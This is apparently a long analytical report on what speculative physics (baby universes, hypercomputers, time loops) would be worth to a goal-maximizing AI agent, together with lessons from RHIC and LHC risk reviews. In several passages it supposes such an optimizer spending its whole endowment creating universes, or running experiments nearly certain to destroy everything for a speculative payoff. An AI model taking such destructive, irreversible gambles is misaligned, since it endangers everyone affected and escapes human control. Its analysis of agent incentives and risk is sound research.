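Since no resources return, a baby universe is valuable only to an agent whose goal counts things it can never reach or observe. In the first diamond-agent example, utility was the mass of diamond that ever exists, which includes any diamond in a baby universe. If the agent valued only diamond in its own region, a new universe would be worth nothing to it.

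An agent that values what baby universes contain might try to create one even if it couldn't control it. The ordinary matter within the agent's reach has a mass of about 5 × 10⁵¹ kilograms, so the 56 kilograms used in an attempt is about 10⁻⁵⁰ of its endowment. Suppose natural processes in the new universe would make only a billionth as much diamond as the agent could make from its whole endowment. Ignoring the resources needed for the machine, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 10⁻⁴¹. The tunnelling estimate at 10¹⁴ GeV is far below that. But the agent presumably assigns a probability far above 10⁻⁴¹ to the estimate being badly wrong, so it might go ahead anyway.

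The agent also might never stop trying to create universes. In the earlier spending formula, research produces a single discovery, and repeated failures reduce what is left to find. Here each additional universe adds as much diamond as the first, and the agent can't see whether its previous attempts worked. *Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions* notes that no signal from inside can reach the creator. Ansoldi and colleagues mention a suggestion that a black hole containing a universe would radiate at a different rate from an ordinary one, which might give the agent some evidence of success. Without such evidence, an agent that finds one attempt worthwhile will keep making more until it has used up its endowment.

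Guth thinks inflation probably produces infinitely many child universes without anyone's help. If so, the total amount of diamond is already infinite, and simple addition can't show that one more universe makes the total larger.

The other complication is more speculative. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, discuss fairly strong evidence that quantum gravity allows a closed universe only one possible state, and a system with only one state can't hold information. They propose that an observer inside could still have rich experiences, which an approximate quantum theory would describe. *It from Bit* (2026) similarly treats a closed universe as trivial when viewed from outside. If this is right, a goal about observers' experiences might still apply to a baby universe, but it isn't clear how much diamond a universe without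 observers would contain.

A new universe could also count as a harm if it contained suffering, which is the worry in the title of Reducing Suffering's *lab universes creating infinite suffering*. An agent that wanted to minimize suffering everywhere might use resources to prevent anyone from creating a universe.

### Huge computers and hypercomputers

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that an ordinary computer, given enough time and memory, could predict anything an experiment can measure. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, distinguishes this from the reverse thesis, that the universe can contain a machine able to run any ordinary program. A hypercomputer could compute things that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory, so using one to get measurable answers would violate the physical Church–Turing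 thesis. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory would not violate it, but would require the reverse thesis to be literally true, with no limit on memory.

A finite computer can also be far too big to build. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that a clever agent might get a googol (10¹⁰⁰) computations out of our universe. To perform 10 to the power of a googol computations, the agent would have to outlast proton decay and get around the second law of thermodynamics. A computation of size 9↑↑4, or 9^(9^(9^9)), wouldn't fit in the observable universe. (The number of digits in 9↑↑4 is a number with about 370 million digits.) Baby universes probably wouldn't help, because a computation spread across them couldn't return a single answer.

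Yudkowsky treats a machine that can run 9↑↑4 steps as equivalent to a hypercomputer for practical purposes, since an agent can't have either. But while the machine can find out whether a program finishes within that many steps, it can't tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish, which a hypercomputer might be able to do.

### Watching an endless computation

General relativity seems to offer a way to build a hypercomputer. Time passes at different rates along different paths, and in some spacetimes a computer can run forever while an observer elsewhere waits only a finite time for the result. These are called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe the arrangement using two paths:

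$$\text{time along the computer's path} = \infty, \qquad \text{time along the observer's path} < \infty$$

The observer's path ends at an event that signals from every point on the computer's path can reach.

*Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes how this could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would work as follows:

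1. A computer orbits a rotating black hole and checks the even numbers one by one.
2. If it finds a number that isn't the sum of two primes, it sends a signal into the hole.
3. An observer falls through the outer horizon towards a second, inner horizon. In the idealized solution, the entire future of the outside universe becomes visible before the observer crosses it.
4. If no signal has arrived by then, there is no counterexample and the conjecture is true.

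The same method would show whether any given program ever finishes. Etesi and Németi apply it to the standard axioms of set theory, using a computer that searches forever for a contradiction.

The fall itself would not necessarily kill the observer. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that tidal forces are negligible in a large, slowly rotating black hole, and astronomers have evidence of rotating holes roughly the size of the solar system. But the idealized solution leaves out at least three problems.

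First, the inner horizon is probably unstable. An observer approaching it would receive all the light that ever falls in from outside within a finite time, so the light's energy would grow without limit. Sakai and colleagues, whose monopoles face the same problem, cite a calculation by Eric Poisson and Werner Israel in which small disturbances make the mass inside the hole grow without limit and produce a singularity. They also cite work by Mihalis Dafermos suggesting that spacetime might continue past this singularity in a weaker mathematical sense. It isn't clear that an observer or a signal would survive.

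Second, black holes evaporate. One with the mass of a billion suns would last about 10⁹⁴ years. Even if the computer performed one step per Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), it would complete only a finite number of steps, about 10¹⁴⁵, before the hole was gone.

Third, the computer needs unlimited memory. A machine with $N$ bits has at most $2^N$ possible states, so a deterministic one must either stop or begin to repeat itself within $2^N$ steps, and running it longer adds nothing. An ordinary computer with about twice the memory could determine whether it ever stops by running the same program and counting the steps. If a region like ours holds only about 10¹²⁰ units of information, as in Susskind's argument, even an eternal black hole wouldn't turn a machine in that region into a hypercomputer.

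The observer in this scheme also can't leave the black hole, so the part of the agent that learned the answer could never use it on the galaxies outside. The 2018 survey mentions other spacetimes, such as anti-de Sitter space, where the observer could stay outside and send the computer in. But anti-de Sitter space has a negative cosmological constant, and our universe's appears to be positive.

### Computing with a loop in time

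A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that such a path creates no paradoxes because the probabilities describing what comes out at the start of the loop must match those describing what goes back in at the end.

Scott Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and colleagues (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, showed that a computer with such a loop could solve the halting problem. The idea is to send a snapshot of a running program around the loop. If the snapshot shows that the program has finished, the computer leaves it alone. Otherwise the computer flips a coin, and either advances the program by one step or resets it to the start. There are then two cases:

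- If the program eventually finishes, the only consistent possibility is that the snapshot shows it finished. Any other possibility would keep leaking into that one.
- If the program never finishes, the consistent probabilities are 1/2 for the start, 1/4 for the first step, 1/8 for the second, and so on.

One look at the snapshot therefore answers the question. But the loop must be able to carry a snapshot of any size, so a limit on stored information rules this out too. Aaronson and John Watrous showed in 2009 that a loop of manageable size solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory and as much time as it needed. Such a loop would be extremely useful because it could save an exponential amount of time, but it wouldn't be a hypercomputer.

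Nobody knows whether closed timelike curves can exist. One proposal uses a traversable wormhole, a tunnel between two regions of spacetime. Ansoldi and colleagues note that there is no evidence of wormholes and that holding one open would take exotic matter with negative energy.

### Why no finite test can confirm a hypercomputer

Suppose the agent finds a device that seems to solve the halting problem, and tests it on a million programs. A table of a million stored answers would pass the same test, as would a fast ordinary computer with a good library of proofs. However many questions the agent asks, some finite machine would give the same answers.

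The agent also can't check every answer the device gives. It can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it stops, but running a program can't confirm that it never finishes, and no ordinary method can find a proof for every program that never does. A single wrong answer would therefore show that the device is fake, but no number of correct answers would establish that it is genuine.

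Some people's view that a finite agent should give hypercomputers a credence of zero seems too strong, because the same reasoning would stop people from believing in any computer much more powerful than their own brains. Evidence can come from the theory behind a device as well as from its answers. If a well-tested theory of physics implied that the device performed infinitely many steps, and the device kept solving problems whose answers were hard to find but easy to check, a high credence would be reasonable. The agent would still be relying on the theory to hold far beyond anything the agent had tested.

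The uncertainty matters only if the agent's goal depends on the difference. If the agent wants the device to find better rocket designs, an enormous finite computer is just as good.

### Which goals gain from computation

A diamond maximizer gets very little from unlimited computation. Better answers help it only by improving its plans, and once the plans are good, the amount of matter limits how much diamond it can make. Suppose it can already make 99% of the diamond that its endowment allows. Perfect plans would then add only about 1% to what it already expects. With a research productivity of 100 in the earlier formula, the agent would devote almost none of its resources to looking for a hypercomputer, even if it were certain that one was possible. Computation might be more valuable if it helped the agent find another source of matter, but the value would then come from the matter.

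By contrast, an agent that values computations for their own sake can gain without limit from unlimited computing. If it wanted to run as many simulated lives as possible, for example, every additional step of computation would add to its total. It can therefore face the same overwhelming incentive as Salamon's genome copiers.

Even this agent has no particular use for the black hole scheme, because the computer outside the hole does all the computing and would perform the same steps if nobody fell in. The agent needs unlimited time, energy and memory. The black hole matters only to an agent that wants to know the answer. In a time loop, consistency seems to supply the final snapshot without anyone running all the steps that lead to it. An agent that values simulated lives would then have to decide whether a life counts if only its last moment ever appeared in the machine.

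The table compares several goals, assuming that each device works.

| What the agent values | Baby universe | Huge ordinary computer | Hypercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond within its reach | Nothing | Better plans | Better plans |
| Diamond anywhere | Possibly a great deal, if carbon exists there | Better plans | Better plans |
| Computations it runs itself | Nothing | Gains with every step | Unlimited, if it really performs endless steps |
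| Answers to mathematical questions | Nothing, since no answers return | Many more answers | Answers that nothing else could provide |
| Less suffering anywhere | Possibly a great loss | Depends on what it runs | Depends on what it runs |

An agent's designers might not have thought about most of these distinctions. "As much diamond as possible" doesn't specify whether diamond in a disconnected universe counts, and under known physics the agent would usually behave the same way on either reading. The difference would appear only once the agent took baby universes seriously. It would have no reason to make them if diamond there didn't count, but might use up everything it had to make them if that diamond did count.

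## What particle-accelerator risk reviews teach

People have already had to decide whether to run experiments that, according to some theory, might destroy the Earth or the universe. The safety reviews for those experiments contain methods an optimizer could use to limit the danger of its own experiments, and some mistakes it should avoid.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a report on the question in 1946. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) finds the report's case against a chain reaction convincing because it relies on well-established physics. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no numerical probability. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that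 the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

A probability appeared later, in a 1959 magazine interview. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced this number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the number up.

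### What reviewers feared at two colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was built to collide gold nuclei. Shortly before it started, some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this wasn't credible, but added that the collider might produce strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was implausible too, but the press soon took up the idea.

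A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly like an atom. But a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat this until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

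*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned from Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and colleagues, considers black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets. A black hole forms when a mass $M$ occupies a radius $R$ so small that $2GM/Rc^2$ reaches 1. To be cautious, the review assumes that all of the collision's energy ends up in the smallest region the flattened nuclei define, and it reports a value of 10⁻²². Its inputs, 10⁴ GeV and 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The published figure overstates the danger, but both values are far below 1.

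A strangelet disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough to be dangerous, their charge to be negative, and the collider to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues consider each of these unlikely. To estimate the last, they use data from lower-energy collisions, in which each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 50 times rarer. They estimate that each strange quark makes it about five times rarer. A dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is about

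$$0.02^{18} \times 0.2^{22} \approx 10^{-46}$$

per collision. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would then have about a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of producing one. Jaffe and colleagues think even this is too high, because it assumes that every such clump turns into a strangelet.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, reaches much higher energies. CERN commissioned its own review before the LHC started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, consider four possibilities:

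- Bubbles of a lower vacuum state. They rely on the cosmic-ray argument to rule these out.
- Magnetic monopoles, which some theories predict would make protons decay. An earlier CERN review calculated that a monopole would destroy about a microgram of matter before it left the Earth.
- Microscopic black holes. The LHC could make these only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances, and the black holes should decay at once.
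- Strangelets. These should be even rarer than at RHIC, because the LHC's collisions are at least as hot and leave fewer protons and neutrons per unit of volume. Strangelets are fragile, and making one in such a collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

### The cosmic-ray argument

All of these theoretical arguments could be wrong, so reviewers also look for evidence that similar collisions have already happened in nature. The cosmic-ray argument is that an experiment is safe because cosmic rays have often produced collisions at least as energetic without disaster. Hut and Rees (1983) used this argument in *How stable is our vacuum?* to assess whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay.

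The argument has to compare the energy available in each collision. When a fast proton of energy $E$ strikes a proton at rest, most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is about

$$E_{\text{collision}} \approx \sqrt{2E\,m_pc^2}$$

where $m_pc^2$, the energy in a proton's mass, is 0.938 GeV. A cosmic-ray proton of 3 × 10²⁰ eV, about as energetic as any ever seen, therefore gives a collision of 750 TeV. The LHC reaches 13.6 TeV, which a cosmic ray can match with only about 10¹⁷ eV.

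Ellis and colleagues estimate how often cosmic rays have produced collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above 10¹⁷ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second, which gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the Earth's whole area and 4.5 billion years. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. Counting collisions with all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹ programmes.

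Vacuum decay allows an even stronger comparison, because a bubble that formed anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to arrive, would have reached us. That region is large enough to include rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays, in which almost none of the energy goes into moving the debris. Hut's *Vacuum Stability* puts the energy of these collisions at up to 10⁸ TeV, seven million times the LHC's.

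If each collision has a probability $q$ of causing a disaster, the chance that $N$ past collisions were all harmless is about $e^{-Nq}$, which is tiny if $q$ is much larger than $1/N$. So $n$ new collisions of the same kind should have at most about an $n/N$ chance of disaster. Jaffe and colleagues update Hut and Rees's calculation and find about 10⁴⁷ past collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and both colliding nuclei have to be heavy, so the bound for gold is 10¹⁰ times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

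The colliders physicists now propose would still produce collisions well within the range of energies that occur in nature. A 100 TeV proton collision, roughly the energy of one proposed successor to the LHC, corresponds to a cosmic ray of about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV. Recent safety work on large colliders deals mostly with more ordinary hazards. The safety concept in the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) focuses on protecting the lives of people on the site and nearby. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) covers lessons from the LHC and cites work on subjects such as machine protection and cryogenics.

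### Products that move too fast

When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates flies forward at nearly the speed of light. The beams in a collider have equal and opposite momentum, so some products might emerge slowly and stay on Earth. If only slow products are dangerous, the Moon's survival is much weaker evidence. (Vacuum decay doesn't have this problem, since a bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light whatever its initial motion.)

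Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, get around this by considering cosmic rays that meet head-on in space with nearly equal energies. Any slow strangelets they made would come to rest in the gas between the stars, and a new star forming from that gas would sweep them up. A dangerous strangelet would then consume the star in something like a supernova. If $p$ is the probability that one collision makes such a strangelet, the calculation goes as follows:

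1. Over 10 billion years, these collisions leave about $10^{-41}p$ strangelets in each cubic centimetre.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it contains about $10^{16}p$ strangelets.
3. A galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars therefore loses about $2.5 \times 10^{16}p$ stars a year.
4. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if there were half as many again. So $p$ must be below about 10⁻¹⁹.

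RHIC's planned collisions would then have at most a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a disaster.

But a strangelet might survive the roughly 10⁻⁷ seconds it takes to come to rest on Earth and still decay long before a star could form. The Moon's survival helps rule out this case only if some strangelets emerge slowly enough to survive in lunar soil. Jaffe and colleagues think the assumptions needed to get around both bounds are contrived, but they admit that observation alone provides no completely satisfactory limit, so they rely mainly on theory for strangelets.

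Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examine the same gap for black holes, supposing that, contrary to theory, the black holes don't decay. Electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is evidence that charged ones are harmless. Neutral ones would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, but white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, could stop them.

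How fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally despite the extra dimensions. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before the black hole destroyed the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed the white dwarfs we observe long before those stars reached their ages of a billion years or more. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance is.

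### Survivor bias

The cosmic-ray argument also needs a reason to count survival as evidence, because people can only observe a past in which they survived, however unlikely that was. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would still look back on billions of years without such an event.

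For strangelets and black holes, they use evidence from objects whose destruction would have left us alive. The other planets in the solar system still exist, and so do many stars more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody would see the destruction before the bubble reached them. Instead, they use the date at which the Earth formed. If disasters happen at random with an average interval of $\tau$, a region survives until time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$. If $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form, the formation dates that observers find should then follow

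$$f_{\text{observed}}(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If $\tau$ is small, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if $\tau$ were much less than a billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that $\tau$ is more than 1.1 billion years. They assume that natural disasters of these kinds are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerator disasters, which limits the accelerator risk to 10⁻¹² a year.

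Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that the exponential factor is correct only if a disaster before the planet formed would have prevented it from forming. A strangelet that drifted through the region beforehand would have done no harm. This seems right, but vacuum decay would prevent a planet from forming there, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument most for vacuum decay. Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000, which could be as low as 10 on the most cautious assumptions about strangelets. For vacuum decay, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by a far larger factor than either.

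An optimizer that has survived its own earlier experiments should make the same correction. If a failed experiment would have destroyed it, its survival is poor evidence that the experiment was safe. It would learn more from effects it could have survived and observed.

### How small a risk is acceptable

Dar and colleagues concluded from their bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is a mistake, because a yearly risk equal to the bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹, would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers similarly described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

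Kent prefers to multiply the probability of disaster by the number of people it would kill, which was about six billion at the time. The table shows the results for the revised bounds over RHIC's planned ten years of running.

| Evidence against strangelets | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting the Moon, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
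| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Gold hitting iron on the Moon, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron hitting the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold hitting iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |

Under the assumptions in the last row, the evidence sets no limit on the risk. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He also compares the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which require continued work to reduce the risk until the chance of killing perhaps five people is less than one in a million per year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years at its present size, about 10¹⁷ future lives are also at stake, and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

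But these are upper bounds, and the real risk may be zero. Kent recommends asking whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound. This is a sensible test for a government that has to reassure the public. An expected-value maximizer would instead use its actual estimate of the probability of disaster, which might be far lower than the bound.

Kent also considers the objection that RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves or enables an enormous number of lives, and that the chance of this, though small, isn't necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He accepts that this could justify taking some risk, but not calling the risk negligible. An optimizer could use a stronger form of the same argument to justify probing unknown physics.

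### Allowing for flaws in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to turn a safety argument into a credence. A review that calculates a tiny probability of disaster is giving the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ is the claim that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

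Take the bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on vacuum decay at RHIC as $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a disaster would have a one-in-a-million chance if it were. The total is then

$$2 \times 10^{-26} \times 0.999 + 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-9}$$

Almost all the risk comes from the second term, so extending the cosmic-ray count until the first bound was 10⁻³⁶ would make no noticeable difference. Finding a second argument that didn't share the first one's assumptions would be much more useful.

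A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The paper by Dar and colleagues derives its bound in about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

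The collider reviews overlooked survivor bias until RHIC had been running for five years. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule out black holes at accelerators. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. The true chance may well be that low, but nobody can justify that much confidence in an argument.

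The hardest number to choose is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that the public would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the risk tolerable, $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ must then be below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Their view seems too pessimistic, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Jaffe and colleagues similarly note that the odd assumptions that invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds don't make dangerous strangelets easier to produce.

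Combining several arguments can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Giddings and Mangano argue first that black holes decay, then that stable ones would keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and finally that dense stars rule out dangerous neutral ones. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would make the combined chance of failure about a hundred times higher.

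Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Extreme physics experiments are different because they could do harm through specific mechanisms.

### Experiments that might end a simulation

If our universe is a computer simulation, an experiment might be dangerous even if it releases no energy. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) considers proposals to look for signs of a simulation in the energies of cosmic rays. If the simulators are studying how human history might have gone, their data could be ruined once people discover they live in a simulation, and the simulators might switch the simulation off.

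Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. The experiment will most likely find nothing, and that result has little value because a better simulation might leave no detectable signs. So the expected value depends almost entirely on what happens if the experiment does find something, and Greene thinks most people would agree that the end of the world is many times worse than the knowledge would be good. The simulators might instead reward the discovery, but nobody seems to have seriously defended the experiments on that basis.

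An optimizer might do so. As an illustration, let $c$ be its credence that it lives in a simulation and $d$ the chance that the experiment would detect this. After a detection, there is a chance $t$ of losing the endowment $V_0$ and a chance $g$ of gaining $V_1$. Ignoring the experiment's cost and any other benefits, the expected gain is

$$cd\,(gV_1 - tV_0)$$

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on $c$ or $d$. Believing that a simulation is very unlikely makes the experiment matter less, but doesn't make it a better idea. If a detection has a 50% chance of leading to termination and a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a reward, the reward must be worth more than 500,000 endowments for the experiment to be worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to the earlier suggestion that a superintelligence might look for ways to influence a richer universe outside ours. Even passively observing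 cosmic rays may not be free information in the sense of Good's theorem, because what the agent learns could change how long its world lasts.

Greene also thinks simulating one's own ancestors in detail could be dangerous, because simulations within simulations could use up the outer computer's resources. This might concern an agent that values simulated lives, but Greene thinks a fixed number of simulated minds would be less risky, since they would need a limited and in principle predictable amount of computing power.

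Greene argues that none of this is Pascal's wager, because the stakes are finite and the possibilities are specific. But the chances of reward and punishment depend on the simulators' motives, about which there is hardly any evidence, so they are much harder to estimate than the number of cosmic rays that have hit the Moon.

### Where an optimizer's decision differs

An agent that controls galaxies would worry little about most of the disasters in the collider reviews. The Earth's mass is about 10⁻²⁷ of the ordinary matter within such an agent's reach. If a strangelet or a black hole could destroy only one planet, the agent could run the experiment on a spare one, and even the certain destruction of that planet would be a trivial loss. The agent would mostly need to worry about vacuum decay, or anything else that could spread between stars.

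The benefits are also on a different scale. Reviewers compared a tiny risk with the ordinary benefits of scientific knowledge, whereas the optimizer may hope for 10³⁰ endowments. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success if that physics is real. The expected gain is ten million endowments. If this were its only chance at the payoff, it would run even an experiment that was almost certain to destroy everything.

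If the agent has other ways to look for the same payoff, it should be much more careful, because a disaster would also end its other research. Let $S$ be the chance that its other research succeeds, given that the physics is real, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a new experiment raises that chance. If the experiment has a small probability $r$ of destroying everything, it changes the agent's expected value by approximately

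$$p\,\Delta V_1 - r\,(V_0 + pSV_1)$$

When the speculative payoff dominates, the experiment is worthwhile only if $\Delta$ is greater than about $rS$. With $S$ close to 1 and $\Delta$ at one in a thousand, the agent would accept at most about a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything. A larger payoff wouldn't raise that limit, but the limit is still about a trillion times the yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ that Kent thought too high for RHIC.

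The cosmic-ray record should also lower the agent's estimate of its chances of finding new resources. A monopole that made protons decay would endanger the Earth, but it could also be a power source that releases most of the energy in ordinary matter's mass. If collisions at LHC energies could make such monopoles, cosmic rays would have left them in the Earth and other bodies, which have survived. The same reasoning counts against any resource that a collision could release without special equipment. It is weaker evidence against resources that need a machine to collect the products, because natural collisions would leave little trace of them.

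The record also covers only certain kinds of events. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that even ultra-high-energy cosmic-ray collisions are a poor way to start vacuum decay, but speculates that a specially prepared incoming wave of Higgs particles might do it. Nature has probably never made such a wave. The forum post *Destroying the universe* gives a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. This is compatible with the bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for RHIC, because that bound is for an accident in ordinary collisions, not a deliberate attempt with far better technology.

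Even the most energetic cosmic-ray collisions provide no direct comparison for experiments above about 10⁸ TeV. The false vacuum in Guth's 10-kilogram baby universe has a typical energy a thousand times higher, the monopoles most likely to destroy protons should have masses at least 10,000 times higher, and the Planck energy is about 100 million times higher. An agent that took the cosmic-ray record seriously would probably look for large gains at these energies, where it has the least evidence that its experiments are safe.

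## The cost, order and timing of experiments

The energies with the least evidence of safety are also the hardest to reach. The collider record is 13.6 TeV, and no machine currently comes close to it. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) reports that the Large Hadron Collider made its last proton collisions in May 2026 and shut down in June for four years of upgrades. CERN wants the upgraded machine to collect about six times as much data as it has so far, at nearly the same energy.

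CERN (2026) prefers the electron–positron Future Circular Collider as its next big machine and plans to decide by 2028 whether to build it. The ring would be 91 kilometres around and cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion). Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the tunnel at slightly more than a third of the cost and the first data at around 2045. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has doubts about the funding, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls how sad American physicists were after Congress cancelled an earlier giant collider in 1993.

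The new collider would reach at most 365 GeV, less than 3% of the LHC's energy. Physicists want it for precise measurements, and a 100 TeV proton collider might follow in the same tunnel.

### What a Planck-energy collider would need

The Planck energy is about 120 trillion times higher than even 100 TeV. To reach it, a ring scaled up from the LHC in proportion to energy would have to be about 2,600 light-years around. Even that ring wouldn't work, because a charged particle radiates energy whenever its path bends, and the loss per turn rises with the fourth power of the particle's energy.

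Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, argue that no accelerator can give a single particle the Planck energy. They go through many designs, including these:

- A ring. Even with a radius of 10²⁸ centimetres, roughly the size of the observable universe, a ring would get protons only to about 4 × 10¹³ GeV, which is 300,000 times too low. (Their formula has one factor upside down. Correcting it gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ GeV, still far too low.)
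- A straight pipe. Electric fields above about 100 million volts per centimetre tear atoms apart, so the pipe would have to be about 100 light-years long, and it would weigh as much as 20,000 Suns. The proton would have to stay within about 10⁻⁹ centimetres of its path. It would also travel so close to the speed of light that a warning sent ahead would arrive too late for anyone to correct the steering.
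- Slingshots around black holes. A particle could gain energy each time it swung around a moving black hole, but it would need about 50 swings, and each one would magnify any error in its aim at least tenfold. The first swing would have to be accurate to about one part in 10⁵⁰, which quantum uncertainty rules out.

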